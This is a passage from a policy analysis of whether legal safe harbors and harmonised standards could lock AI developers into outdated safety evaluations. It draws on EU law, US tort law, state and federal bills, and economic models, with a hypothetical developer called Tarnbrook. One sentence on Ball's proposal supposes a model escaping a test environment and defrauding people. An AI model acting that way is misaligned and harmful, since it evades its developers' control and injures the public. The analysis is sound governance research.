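This lets the Commission remove protection from a weak clause without waiting for a new edition. If it found that a standard's hacking questions were out of date, it could cite the rest and leave Tarnbrook to prove that its hacking tests were adequate. But it could not use a restriction to give the network trial a presumption of conformity, because the trial would first have to be in a cited standard or a common specification.

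#### Formal objections

The Commission imposed those limits when it first cited EN 18031. Under Article 11 of *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012*, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection to a standard already cited in the Official Journal. It must explain to the Commission why it thinks the standard does not entirely satisfy the law it is meant to support. After consulting a committee or other experts, the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A formal objection can also be made before the first citation.

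AI companies, researchers and the hospital cannot file a formal objection themselves and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to do it. An evaluation of the regulation, set out in a Council of the EU document, reports that people consider the objection procedure "too long, cumbersome and inefficient". Orgalim, which represents Europe's technology industries, wants smoother objections and an easier way to revise existing harmonised standards. Its members benefit from the presumption, so their complaint is good evidence that revision is slow even when industry wants it.

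The Commission planned to propose a revision of the regulation by the end of September 2026 as part of a larger European Product Act, according to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation.

### Does an optional standard become the norm?

Critics of harmonised standards often argue that they are voluntary only in name, because the presumption of conformity makes every other way of showing compliance more expensive. The extra cost varies greatly across EU law.

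The extra cost of departing from the standard can be high if the company then has to pay for an outside assessment. EN 18031 worked this way, and the AI Act has a similar rule for AI in some regulated products. As amended in 2026, the Act lets a manufacturer that has the option of assessing its own product do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A manufacturer with a better method of its own then has to weigh the improvement against the cost and delay of an outside assessment.

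Customers can add to the pressure to follow a voluntary standard. In 2012, in *Fra.bo v DVGW* (C-171/11), the Court of Justice considered German rules which presumed that copper pipe fittings certified by a private body, DVGW, met the legal requirements. Manufacturers could prove compliance in other ways, but almost all German customers bought only certified fittings, so in practice manufacturers needed the certificate to do business there. The standard still changed. The dispute arose because DVGW had added a 3,000-hour test and then cancelled the certificate of an Italian manufacturer that had not supplied a positive result.

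The claim is weaker for most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Their providers carry out their own assessments whether or not they use a standard, so departing from one does not mean paying an outside body. Providers that depart from a standard do lose legal certainty, and they have to explain their own method if an authority asks. Sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under a regulator's supervision, are not an equal substitute, because completing one does not give a company a presumption of conformity. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* suggests this could put companies off joining.

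For frontier models, the extra cost would be even lower relative to the developer's size. The Act does not require an outside body to certify a general-purpose model before release. A developer that ignored a future standard would have to persuade the Commission that its own measures were adequate, as Meta already has to do. Large developers have the lawyers and safety researchers to make that case. A small company with a model just above the systemic-risk threshold might follow the standard because it could not afford them.

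So the claim holds well for products that would otherwise need an outside assessment, but for frontier developers it is mostly a prediction. A standard would probably still become the usual starting point, and therefore a common minimum, because the AI Office would know it well and companies could cite it with little explanation. It would become a ceiling only if companies also had reasons not to go beyond it, and the presumption gives them such a reason mainly when a better method has to replace one the standard requires.

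## What protection do US laws and proposals offer?

The United States has no federal statute like the AI Act, so much of the legal pressure on American developers comes from the states. A few states have passed AI laws, but most claims for harm fall under tort law, which judges have developed case by case. Under tort law, following an industry practice or a statute already counts somewhat in a company's favor, and a safe harbor gives the company more protection than that.

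### The default in tort law

In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard storm warnings on the radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working radios. In 1932, a federal appeals court held their owner liable, even though hardly any tug companies supplied radios. In the decision, *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

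The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, adopts this rule in section 13. Following custom is evidence that a defendant was careful, but it "does not preclude a finding of negligence". Section 16 has a similar rule for statutes, under which a company that obeyed the law may still have been negligent if it should have taken further precautions. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient, unless a legislature has told them otherwise.

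This default already works against lock-in. If Tarnbrook still relies on the old hacking questions after researchers have published the network trial, the hospital can argue that a careful developer would have run the trial, even if none of Tarnbrook's competitors did. Relying on the old questions becomes a weaker defence as the network trial, which is the better test, becomes known and affordable.

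Tarnbrook also risks little by being the first to replace the questions with a better trial. Under section 13, departing from custom is evidence of negligence only if it increases risk, so the change should not count against Tarnbrook. A cited European standard that required the questions would leave the company less room to replace them.

This pressure is weaker if developers don't expect to lose in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular model. Courts may also refuse to hold a developer responsible for what criminals did with its product, as some have with gun manufacturers. A final judgment can take years or decades, and most viable claims settle before a court sets a precedent. Damages from the largest disasters could exceed everything the developer owns, so the threat of liability would no longer match the harm.

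Even so, van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law can adapt faster than regulation in one respect. After harm has happened, a court can judge a developer's precautions on the facts of the case, even if no one updated a rule beforehand.

### Which version of a framework counts

Several states' AI laws refer to outside standards. Some of these laws reward companies for following the standards, while others only require companies to explain how they use them.

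| Law | What the company follows | Which version | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2025) | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised risk management framework | The "most recent version" of the NIST profile. The statute sets no version for other frameworks. | An affirmative defence, if the company found the violation itself |
| Colorado (original 2024 text) | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, or a recognised alternative | The "latest version" of the NIST framework | An affirmative defence, if the company found and fixed the violation |
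| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The developer's own published framework, which has to explain how it uses outside standards | No outside document named | No shield |

The Texas law bans a short list of practices, such as building AI meant to encourage self-harm, and only the state attorney general can enforce it. To use the defence, a company has to discover its violation through an internal review while it "substantially complies" with the NIST profile or another recognised framework. The defence covers only claims under this law, so the hospital's negligence suit against Tarnbrook could go ahead.

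The words "most recent version" stop a company from relying on a superseded NIST profile. They do not apply to the alternatives, so a company that followed a superseded edition of ISO/IEC 42001 could still argue that it qualified.

NIST's documents mostly describe how to organise risk management, so Tarnbrook could satisfy them with either the old questions or the network trial. The Texas defence is therefore unlikely to keep companies using old tests, but it also does little to move them to better ones.

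Colorado's original law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. Companies that met the law's own requirements got a rebuttable presumption that they had taken such care. Those requirements included one for deployers, the businesses that use the systems, to run a risk management programme aligned with a recognised framework. The law therefore both required deployers to follow a framework and gave them legal protection for doing so, a combination Fryc calls a "complicated middle ground".

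The original text also let the attorney general designate further frameworks for the defence, so the state could have recognised a better one without passing a new law. The Colorado AI Policy Working Group's proposed revision removed all references to outside standards, so a defence based on following them could not remain as originally written.

The disclosure laws in California and New York apply directly to frontier developers, but neither gives a developer any protection for following a particular standard. California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating "industry-consensus best practices", and to review it at least once a year. New York requires them to explain how they "handle" outside standards.

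Disclosure could strengthen the tort default. If Tarnbrook's published framework showed that it still relied on the old questions, the hospital's lawyers could learn this without access to internal documents. They would still have to prove that a careful developer would have done more and that the better test would have prevented the harm.

### Private bodies that set the standards

The most developed US proposal for a safe harbor, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), would let private organisations set the standards. A government commission would license organisations that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Each would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would then audit them every year.

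The reward would be immunity from tort claims over misuse, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, for example if a model escaped from a test environment and began defrauding people. The private body could withdraw protection from a developer that broke the body's standards, and the commission could revoke the private body's licence.

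In a misuse case like the hospital's, relying on an outdated benchmark would probably be ordinary negligence at most, which Ball's proposal would excuse. For misuse, the proposal would largely remove the pressure that *The T.J. Hooper* puts on companies to adopt better methods, and the private bodies would have to supply it instead.

#### The case for the proposal

Ball argues mainly that legislation would provide certainty. Without it, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI would write the first substantive safety standards, in whatever cases happened to reach them. Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm.

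Litigation is also an expensive way to compensate victims. Ball cites estimates that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in tort cases, with most of the rest going to lawyers and administration. Under the federal compensation programme for vaccine injuries, they receive about 85%. But Ball's proposal contains no compensation fund, so victims of misuse who lost their claims against developers would have to seek compensation from the person who misused the model.

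Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. People who lose money to a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company, because the technology has too many uses for its provider to be held responsible for all of them. The comparison is weaker where a developer can recognise and block a dangerous use. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts have recently allowed suits against manufacturers of other products for failing to install reasonably effective safeguards against misuse.

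The other argument for Ball's plan is that licensed bodies would compete. They could try different methods, and some could specialise, for instance in AI agents or in models whose weights are public. Ball expects them to use AI to write evaluations and monitor developers. A private body could replace the hacking questions with the network trial once it was convinced the trial was better, without waiting for a legislature or a committee of national standards bodies. In theory this is a good answer to lock-in, provided the bodies want to keep their standards current.

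#### A shield stronger than negligence law

California lawmakers considered a safe harbor in SB 813. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis of the original bill, describes an affirmative defence for any defendant whose AI model or application had a certificate from a private body when the injury occurred. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

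The bill was much more generous than Ball's proposal. It covered accidents as well as misuse, protected businesses that used the AI as well as its developer, and excused recklessness. The committee's staff imagined a company that bought certified software for self-driving cars, noticed serious safety problems and put the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not hold the company or the developer liable under the bill.

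Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association that opposed the bill, argued that the shield was unnecessary because a developer that followed a private body's good standards could already show this in court. It also argued that victims should not lose their case because a developer had followed poor standards. This is a strong objection, because it leaves certainty as the shield's main advantage over existing law, and a developer that followed a poor standard would have that certainty too.

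The committee's staff also wrote that the shield would leave certified developers with "little economic reason" to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required. They called this a "check-the-box" approach.

Under the original bill, the defence depended on holding a certificate "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries", which matters for lock-in. If Tarnbrook had obtained its certificate with the old questions, and the certificate was still valid when criminals attacked the hospital, the defence would apply even if better tests existed by then. The drafters did anticipate that methods would age, so the attorney general could revoke a private body's designation if new technology made its methods obsolete, and each designation expired after three years. Each body also had to specify which model updates would require a new certificate.

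These provisions depended on the attorney general being able to recognise an obsolete test. The bill specified no way for the office to monitor the private bodies beyond reading their annual reports and self-audits, and it prohibited the attorney general from modifying their plans. Three years between scheduled reviews is also a long time in this field.

#### A race to the bottom

Private bodies that compete for developers' business may set easier standards to win it. In The Dispatch's *Don’t Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, the policy researcher Anton Leicht compares these bodies to the credit rating agencies, which gave good ratings to risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis and faced scrutiny only after the damage.

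Ball's proposal gives developers a reason to avoid organisations known to be careless. If one developer causes a major harm because its organisation supervised it badly, the commission can revoke the organisation's licence, and all of its member developers then lose their protection.

The threat of revocation is most convincing against a small organisation with few clients. If most leading developers had joined the same organisation, revocation would expose all of them to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. It is therefore poorly suited to dealing with outdated tests, since an organisation could apply an old benchmark honestly and carefully for years. The commission would have a better chance to object during its periodic licence reviews.

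Leicht sees another problem in the incentive to join. Developers will want the shield only if they fear ordinary liability even when they have been careful. Making tort law more predictable would reduce that fear and make certification less appealing. He also worries that governments would lose expertise if they left the detailed work to private bodies, even though only governments can stop a dangerous release.

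Ball offers some weaker versions of the immunity. One would cover only harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Another would replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care that covers all tort claims. Ball accepts that some companies might not join if they got only a presumption.

#### What California enacted

Fathom, the organisation that sponsored SB 813, hoped to become one of the private bodies. Ball was a fellow there when he published his proposal, though he wrote that the views in it were his own. The bill's opponents included technology industry groups and consumer advocates. One of the industry groups, TechNet, wanted California to build on established standards bodies such as ISO and feared that the new organisations would give the industry too little say.

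In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption that would protect only developers. Later versions dropped the presumption too. The final text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), became law on 9 September 2026. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

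That is essentially the default from *The T.J. Hooper*. Tarnbrook could show the court its audit, and the hospital could reply that the auditor used an outdated test. The law sets no rule about which version of a standard the auditor must use, but this does little harm when the court can decide how much weight to give an old audit.

California kept the private auditors. Its Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028 and revise them regularly to reflect new technology and emerging best practices. Developers do not have to hire one, but they might do so to win the trust of customers and government buyers. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested that this trust could be enough incentive. If developers do hire them, it will suggest that outside audits can spread without a liability shield.

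### State liability bills in 2026

Lawmakers elsewhere have continued to propose stronger protection. Fryc describes similar bills, then pending, in Illinois (SB 3502 and SB 3590), Maryland (HB 712) and Vermont (H 792). They would protect AI developers from product liability lawsuits, in which people seek compensation for harm caused by a defective product.

A developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks, and red-teaming results. Deployers would only need a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards.

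The phrase "industry best practices" is not tied to a date or an edition, but it could let the industry judge its own precautions, which Hand refused to allow. If every developer used the old questions, Tarnbrook could claim they were the industry's best practice. The hospital might answer that "best" means the best method any developer uses, so one competitor's switch to the network trial would raise the standard for everyone. Under either reading, a better test that only academic researchers used might not count.

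Fryc describes two other bills that differ in which standards they accept. Washington's HB 2157 would presume that companies comply with its rules if they follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. New York's S 1169 would require a risk management policy based on NIST's framework or on another standard that the attorney general designates.

#### Immunity for publishing a safety plan

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, offered frontier developers the strongest protection. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that its model caused unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). It would also have to publish safety and transparency reports (Tolomia, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, 2026).

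OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by PPC Land said such approaches focus on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) called the bill's requirements a very low bar and thought it was unlikely to pass.

Here the developer would write the protected text itself. Tarnbrook could publish a plan based on the old questions and keep its immunity after better tests appeared, as long as its conduct was not reckless. The recklessness exception would leave some pressure to improve, since a developer might lose its immunity if it released a model knowing that its test no longer detected dangerous abilities. An ordinary failure to keep up with research would not put that immunity at risk.

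Illinois enacted a frontier safety law in 2026, but it follows the disclosure model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those in California and New York. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must publish a framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, review before deployment and protection of model weights. They must also file a transparency report before deploying a new or modified frontier model.

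### Federal proposals

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require private verification for the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that grow with the size of the company. Large frontier developers would have to publish a framework, follow it and undergo an annual independent audit. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether their measures were good enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Companies that broke these rules could face civil penalties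 of up to $1 million per violation per day.

The summary contains no liability shield. The law would require developers to hire verifiers, so immunity would not be needed as an incentive. Verifiers would also do more than check whether a developer follows its own framework. If Tarnbrook were large enough to need a verifier, the verifier could conclude that the old questions no longer provided enough evidence about risk, even if Tarnbrook's framework still named them.

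Fathom had sponsored a broad shield in California, but it also supported this bill, whose summary includes none. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place" would not work, but that competing verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes would.

The FRONTIER Act could still slow change by barring states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Its sponsors are targeting laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the federal requirements fell behind, states could not add stricter ones on those subjects. A new Commerce Department official would have the power to set minimum requirements for frameworks, so updates would depend largely on that official. The bill preserves generally applicable laws, so the hospital should still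 be able to sue for negligence.

In September 2026, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were leading talks on a separate bill, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would require developers to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published the text. The bill's effect on lock-in would depend on whether courts could still hear ordinary negligence claims and on who chose the safety tests.

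Other federal proposals would keep or extend liability. Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would make developers liable under federal law for harm to businesses and consumers, and has a separate part on "unconscionable liability limitations", according to the list of its contents on Congress.wiki (2025). Ball has also drafted a federal statute. In its findings, Ball criticises state rules on how developers design, train and test their models, but favours preserving general state laws, including the common law on which negligence claims rest.

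## Why might legal protection stop a company from improving its safety work?

A company with legal protection may stop improving its safety work for four reasons. It may get no legal benefit from doing more than the code requires. It may fear losing its protection if it changes its methods. Its auditors and regulators may check only what the code mentions, and its staff and tools may be tied to the old methods. Van der Merwe and colleagues focus on the first reason, and warn that legal protections that depend on following a standard could "ossify" AI safety practice while the field still understands little.

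### No legal gain from doing more

Ordinary liability gives a developer a reason to keep reducing risk after it has met every published standard, because preventing accidents also avoids lawsuits. Full immunity removes that reason. According to the Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards*, this is apparently why US courts have long been reluctant to treat compliance as proof of care.

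The size of the effect depends on how much liability the company would face without the protection. Suppose an attack using Tarnbrook's model would cause €2 billion of harm. If Tarnbrook ignores the code, the chance of such an attack is 4% a year. Following the code, with its old hacking questions, costs €15 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Adding the network trial and fixing the problems it reveals costs another €10 million and cuts the chance to 1%. Tarnbrook cares only about money, so it chooses the option with the lowest total of safety spending and expected damages.

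| Yearly cost to Tarnbrook (€ million) | Always liable, no shield | Always liable, immunity for following the code | Liable one time in five, no shield | Liable one time in five, immunity for following the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No code (4% risk) | 80 | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Code (2% risk) | 15 + 40 = 55 | 15 | 15 + 8 = 23 | 15 |
| Code plus upgrade (1% risk) | 25 + 20 = 45 | 25 | 25 + 4 = 29 | 25 |
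| Tarnbrook's choice | Upgrade | Code | Nothing | Code |

If courts always make Tarnbrook pay for the harm it causes, it buys the upgrade. This is also the best result for society, because Tarnbrook's costs then include all the harm. If following the code gives Tarnbrook immunity, the €10 million upgrade brings no legal benefit, so Tarnbrook skips it and the risk stays at 2%.

The result is different if victims can rarely prove where an attack came from, so that Tarnbrook pays only one time in five. Without a shield, Tarnbrook's cheapest option is to do nothing. A shield makes following the code €1 million cheaper than ignoring it, so Tarnbrook follows it and the risk falls from 4% to 2%. A shield that discourages some companies from exceeding the code can therefore still improve safety at companies that would otherwise fall short of it.

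With these numbers and no shield, Tarnbrook does nothing if its chance of having to pay is below 37.5%, follows the code between 37.5% and 50%, and buys the upgrade above 50%. With immunity, it follows the code whenever that chance is above 18.75%. So the shield improves practice between 18.75% and 37.5%, makes no difference between 37.5% and 50%, and makes practice worse above 50%. Below 18.75%, the risk of liability is too low for immunity to be worth €15 million to Tarnbrook, so the shield again makes no difference.

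Few shields are completely reliable, since a court may decide that the company did not follow the code. Suppose Tarnbrook would always have to pay without the shield, and the shield works with probability *r*. The code then costs 15 + 40(1 − *r*) and the upgrade costs 25 + 20(1 − *r*). The upgrade is cheaper when 20(1 − *r*) is greater than 10, so when *r* is below one half. Tarnbrook would therefore still have enough reason to buy the upgrade if the shield were a presumption that victims usually rebut, but not if it were a defence that usually succeeds.

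### A legal minimum works differently from a shield

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s, though usually with compulsory standards rather than voluntary codes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) examines how much care companies take when they must meet a minimum standard and can still be sued.

In Shavell's model, an accident at a company would cause harm *h*. The company knows its own *h*, but the regulator knows only how *h* varies across companies. Spending *x* on care lowers the probability of an accident, *p*(*x*), though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. The socially best level of spending minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. But victims sue only with probability *q*, and the company can't pay more than its assets, *y*. The company therefore minimises *x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*),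 and usually spends too little.

A single standard for all companies is too strict for those that pose little risk and too lax for those that pose a lot. If the law combines a standard with the threat of lawsuits, each company spends on safety the larger of what the standard requires and what the threat makes worthwhile.

Shavell works through a case in which harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Without lawsuits, the best standard would require companies to spend $86.12 on care. If companies have $80,000 in assets and victims sue 90% of the time, the regulator can lower the standard to $70. That standard affects only companies that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, and all the others choose to spend more. If companies have $60,000 in assets and victims sue only half the time, the best standard is again $86.12, and no company spends more than that.

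So companies can have good reason to exceed a standard, but only while the threat of liability is strong enough. In Shavell's model, meeting the standard brings no immunity. If it did, the companies that now spend more than $70 would have no financial reason to keep doing so.

Limited assets alone can remove the incentive to improve safety. If Tarnbrook were always liable but had only €500 million, it would pay for only a quarter of the harm. Doing nothing would then cost it €20 million a year, compared with €25 million for following the code and €30 million for the upgrade, so it would do nothing.

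De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci (2007), in *Soft Regulators, Tough Judges*, show that a fairly low minimum can sometimes lead companies to take full care. Their result depends largely on the rule in negligence law that a company that takes reasonable care owes no damages. Suppose that courts regard the network trial as reasonable care, and that Tarnbrook has to pay damages 30% of the time if it has done less. Tarnbrook does nothing, because that costs €24 million, while the code alone costs €27 million and the upgrade costs €25 million with no damages.

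In this example, the same code gets a better result as a compulsory minimum than as a source of immunity. If the law requires Tarnbrook to follow at least the code, Tarnbrook goes straight to the upgrade, because stopping at the code would mean paying for both the code and damages. If following the code instead gives immunity, Tarnbrook stops there and pays €15 million.

#### The economic case for immunity

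De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci name Huber and Viscusi among the scholars who have argued that compliance with regulation should bring immunity. Huber and Viscusi assumed that regulators are better than courts at deciding how much risk society should accept. That assumption is harder to believe when a code becomes outdated within months.

More recently, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, assumed that courts sometimes mistakenly order a safe company to pay for precautions it didn't need to take. Fear of such mistakes may keep the company from operating, which is a loss to society if its product has benefits it can't charge for. A regulator can reduce this fear by judging companies in advance and limiting the liability of those it finds safe.

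Regulators make mistakes too, so legal protection will also cover some unsafe companies. Schwartzstein and Shleifer find that full immunity is still best if society gains from having even those companies operate without precautions. Otherwise, the law should only reduce the damages that protected companies owe. They suggest that immunity might suit vaccines but not airplanes.

By that test, Tarnbrook might deserve immunity, because the benefits of a widely used model could easily exceed the €80 million a year in expected harm. Immunity would be harder to justify for a model that might cause a far larger catastrophe. The theory also covers only one round of decisions, so it doesn't account for standards becoming outdated. It therefore supports a shield that helps companies enter a market more strongly than it supports one that lasts for years without revision.

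Negligence law can also discourage safety work directly. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that companies may avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could later help a plaintiff. If Tarnbrook ran the network trial and fixed only some of the weaknesses, the hospital's lawyers could use the results against it. A shield might make Tarnbrook more willing to run the trial. Legislatures could also take a narrower approach by requiring such investigations, or treating them as evidence of care, without shielding a company from liability for how it responds to the results.

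### Fear of losing protection

In the table, Tarnbrook keeps its immunity when it buys the upgrade, but might lose that immunity if it replaced the questions named in the code with the network trial.

Suppose the trial reduces the risk to 1% and costs the same as the questions, so Tarnbrook's total spending stays at €15 million. If there is a 10% chance that a court will say Tarnbrook no longer follows the code, switching to the trial adds €2 million in expected damages (10% of €20 million), so Tarnbrook keeps the questions. A company that gains nothing from doing more will turn down improvements that cost money, and fear of losing its legal protection may lead it to turn down free ones too.

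A company has reason to fear losing protection by changing its methods only if the text names a method or leaves it unclear whether an alternative counts. It has much less reason to worry if the text requires "appropriate" testing, though a nervous legal department may still prefer methods the regulator has accepted before.

Departing from common practice can be legally risky even without a safe harbor. In *Torts and Innovation*, Parchomovsky and Stein (2008) argue that when courts judge care by custom, they in effect tax innovators and subsidise companies that copy conventional technology. US courts treat custom only as evidence, but a company with a new method may still have to prove to a jury that the method is safer, while a company that followed custom can defend itself more easily. AI testing is too new to have much settled custom, although a code that most developers sign could create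 some.

Courts could reduce the problem by making the required level of care depend on the technology a company chose. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2014) propose this in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, where they show that companies may adopt safer technology too rarely or too often when courts can't verify what it cost them.

### Audits that check against the text

A company may also stop improving its safety work because of who checks that work. In *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, Shavell (2012) contrasts regulators, who usually check compliance whether or not anybody has been hurt, with courts, which look at a company's precautions only after harm. Courts therefore have fewer cases and should examine each in more detail.

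An auditor who has to visit many companies will prefer things that are easy to verify. At Tarnbrook, the auditor asks for the scores on the hacking questions, so the safety team spends its time preparing them. Nobody asks about the network trial. A court might have given Tarnbrook credit for the trial, but a manager deciding next year's budget is more likely to remember the audit.

The problem is worse if a company treats passing the check as a substitute for thinking about risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts behind formal compliance.

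Some kinds of care are hard to put into a checklist. Bentata (2013) examined French court decisions about environmental accidents at companies that had complied with the regulations. Liability seemed to encourage care that regulators could not cover at reasonable cost, especially in how people behaved and how the organisation was run. Judges were also stricter with the most heavily regulated companies than with smaller private ones, which is the opposite of a safe harbor. Bentata studied judgments, so any effect on companies' behaviour is an inference. It is plausible for AI, because an important part of safety is how managers respond when a test result worries their staff.

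Audits do not have to narrow a company's work. An auditor who has seen the network trial at another developer can ask how Tarnbrook knows that its model can't break into a hospital, and may spread the better method faster than a lawsuit would. For this to work, auditors need enough expertise to judge a method that the code does not mention, and a rule that lets them act on that judgement.

### Staff and tools built around the old method

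Tarnbrook has software for running the hacking questions, employees who know how to interpret the results, and scores for all its earlier models. If it switches to another method, it has to rebuild the software, retrain people and give up an easy comparison with its earlier models. This would be true without any law. But a code that names one method encourages every company to invest in it, so more of them have something to lose when a better method appears.

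Companies may also wait for one another. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, ask whether the benefits of a common standard can trap an industry in an inferior one. They find that this doesn't happen if all the firms have complete information and the same preferences. If firms are unsure about one another, the industry can suffer from "excess inertia" and keep the old standard even though a better one is available. Each firm might be glad to switch if the others did too, but not want to switch alone.

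Tarnbrook could be in this position if its customers and the AI Office want scores they can compare across developers. The network trial would give Tarnbrook better information, but no other developer's results would be in the same form. Still, this trap is probably weaker for safety tests than for products that have to work together, such as telephones, because a test that finds a dangerous weakness is useful to Tarnbrook even if no competitor runs it.

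A code can also help companies switch together. Farrell and Saloner consider how far communication can solve this coordination problem, and the signatories of the EU code already have a taskforce where they could discuss a change. If a new edition named the network trial, every developer would know that the others were about to switch too. Investment in old tools therefore delays progress most when the code is specific and rarely revised.

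### Reasons to improve that don't depend on the shield

The table assumes that damages are Tarnbrook's only reason to avoid an attack, but a real company has others. The upgrade costs €10 million a year and makes an attack one percentage point less likely. Even under full immunity, it pays for itself if an attack would cost Tarnbrook more than €1 billion in ways that immunity doesn't cover, such as lost customers or a regulator's order to withdraw the model. A leading developer with billions in revenue could quite possibly lose that much, but a small company may not have €1 billion to lose.

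A shield might also weaken the reputational pressure on a company, which depends on people finding out what happened. Wildeford thinks companies take the reputational stakes of public commitments seriously because breaking them can lead to outrage and government action, but only if governments and the public keep paying attention. Deffains and Fluet (2012) model how stigma encourages care under different liability rules. The public can learn from a finding of negligence that a company was careless, but if a shield ends the case early, there may never be such a finding.

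Large business customers have the bargaining power to get better testing, but they will mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank that buys Tarnbrook's model wants to know that it won't leak the bank's data, and has less reason to pay extra to stop criminals from using the model against a hospital.

Insurers could charge careful developers less. Kierans and colleagues cite nuclear security research that found insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly looked at an operator's overall governance, not just whether it met the minimum rules. But immunity removes claims a liability insurer might have to pay, so the insurer has less reason to reward careful developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that insurers may find catastrophic AI risks impossible to cover, and that some researchers think people overstate how much insurers influence the companies they insure. In 2024 it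 was not publicly clear whether frontier developers had this kind of insurance.

Safety researchers may want to replace a test they know is poor, regardless of what the law rewards. How much they can do depends on whether managers give them the time and computing power.

Better safety methods can also make money. If the network trial helped Tarnbrook sell its model to security companies or find out which of its filters were unnecessary, the company might earn back the €10 million even without a legal benefit. A shield is therefore less likely to hold back methods that also improve the product, and lock-in should be easiest to find in safety work that is expensive, delays releases and mostly protects outsiders.

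### Who decides what the standard measures?

Companies also help write the texts that later protect them. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that developers use safety research to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Companies present evaluations as rigorous enough for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, but too "nascent" for binding rules. More research, some of it funded by the same companies, then makes the evaluations look more authoritative and the voluntary commitments more adequate.

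In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to SB 1047, a California safety bill, by saying that the immaturity of evaluation science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have helped pay for a fund that supports independent research on evaluations. When Anthropic published its framework in 2023, it assured customers that the framework would not change current uses of its Claude models.

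If a safe harbor then protects companies that run these evaluations, measures the industry chose for itself become the legal benchmark. Anyone who prefers another approach, such as stricter limits on release, has to argue against a method regulators already accept.

The examples show that companies make this argument, but not that regulators would have chosen stricter rules without it. Yew and Judge do not claim that evaluations fail to protect people. Amodei also had a point, because a statute that named the best tests of 2024 would have soon become outdated. But if evaluations are too immature and unreliable for the law to require, passing them is a weak basis for giving a company immunity after a disaster.

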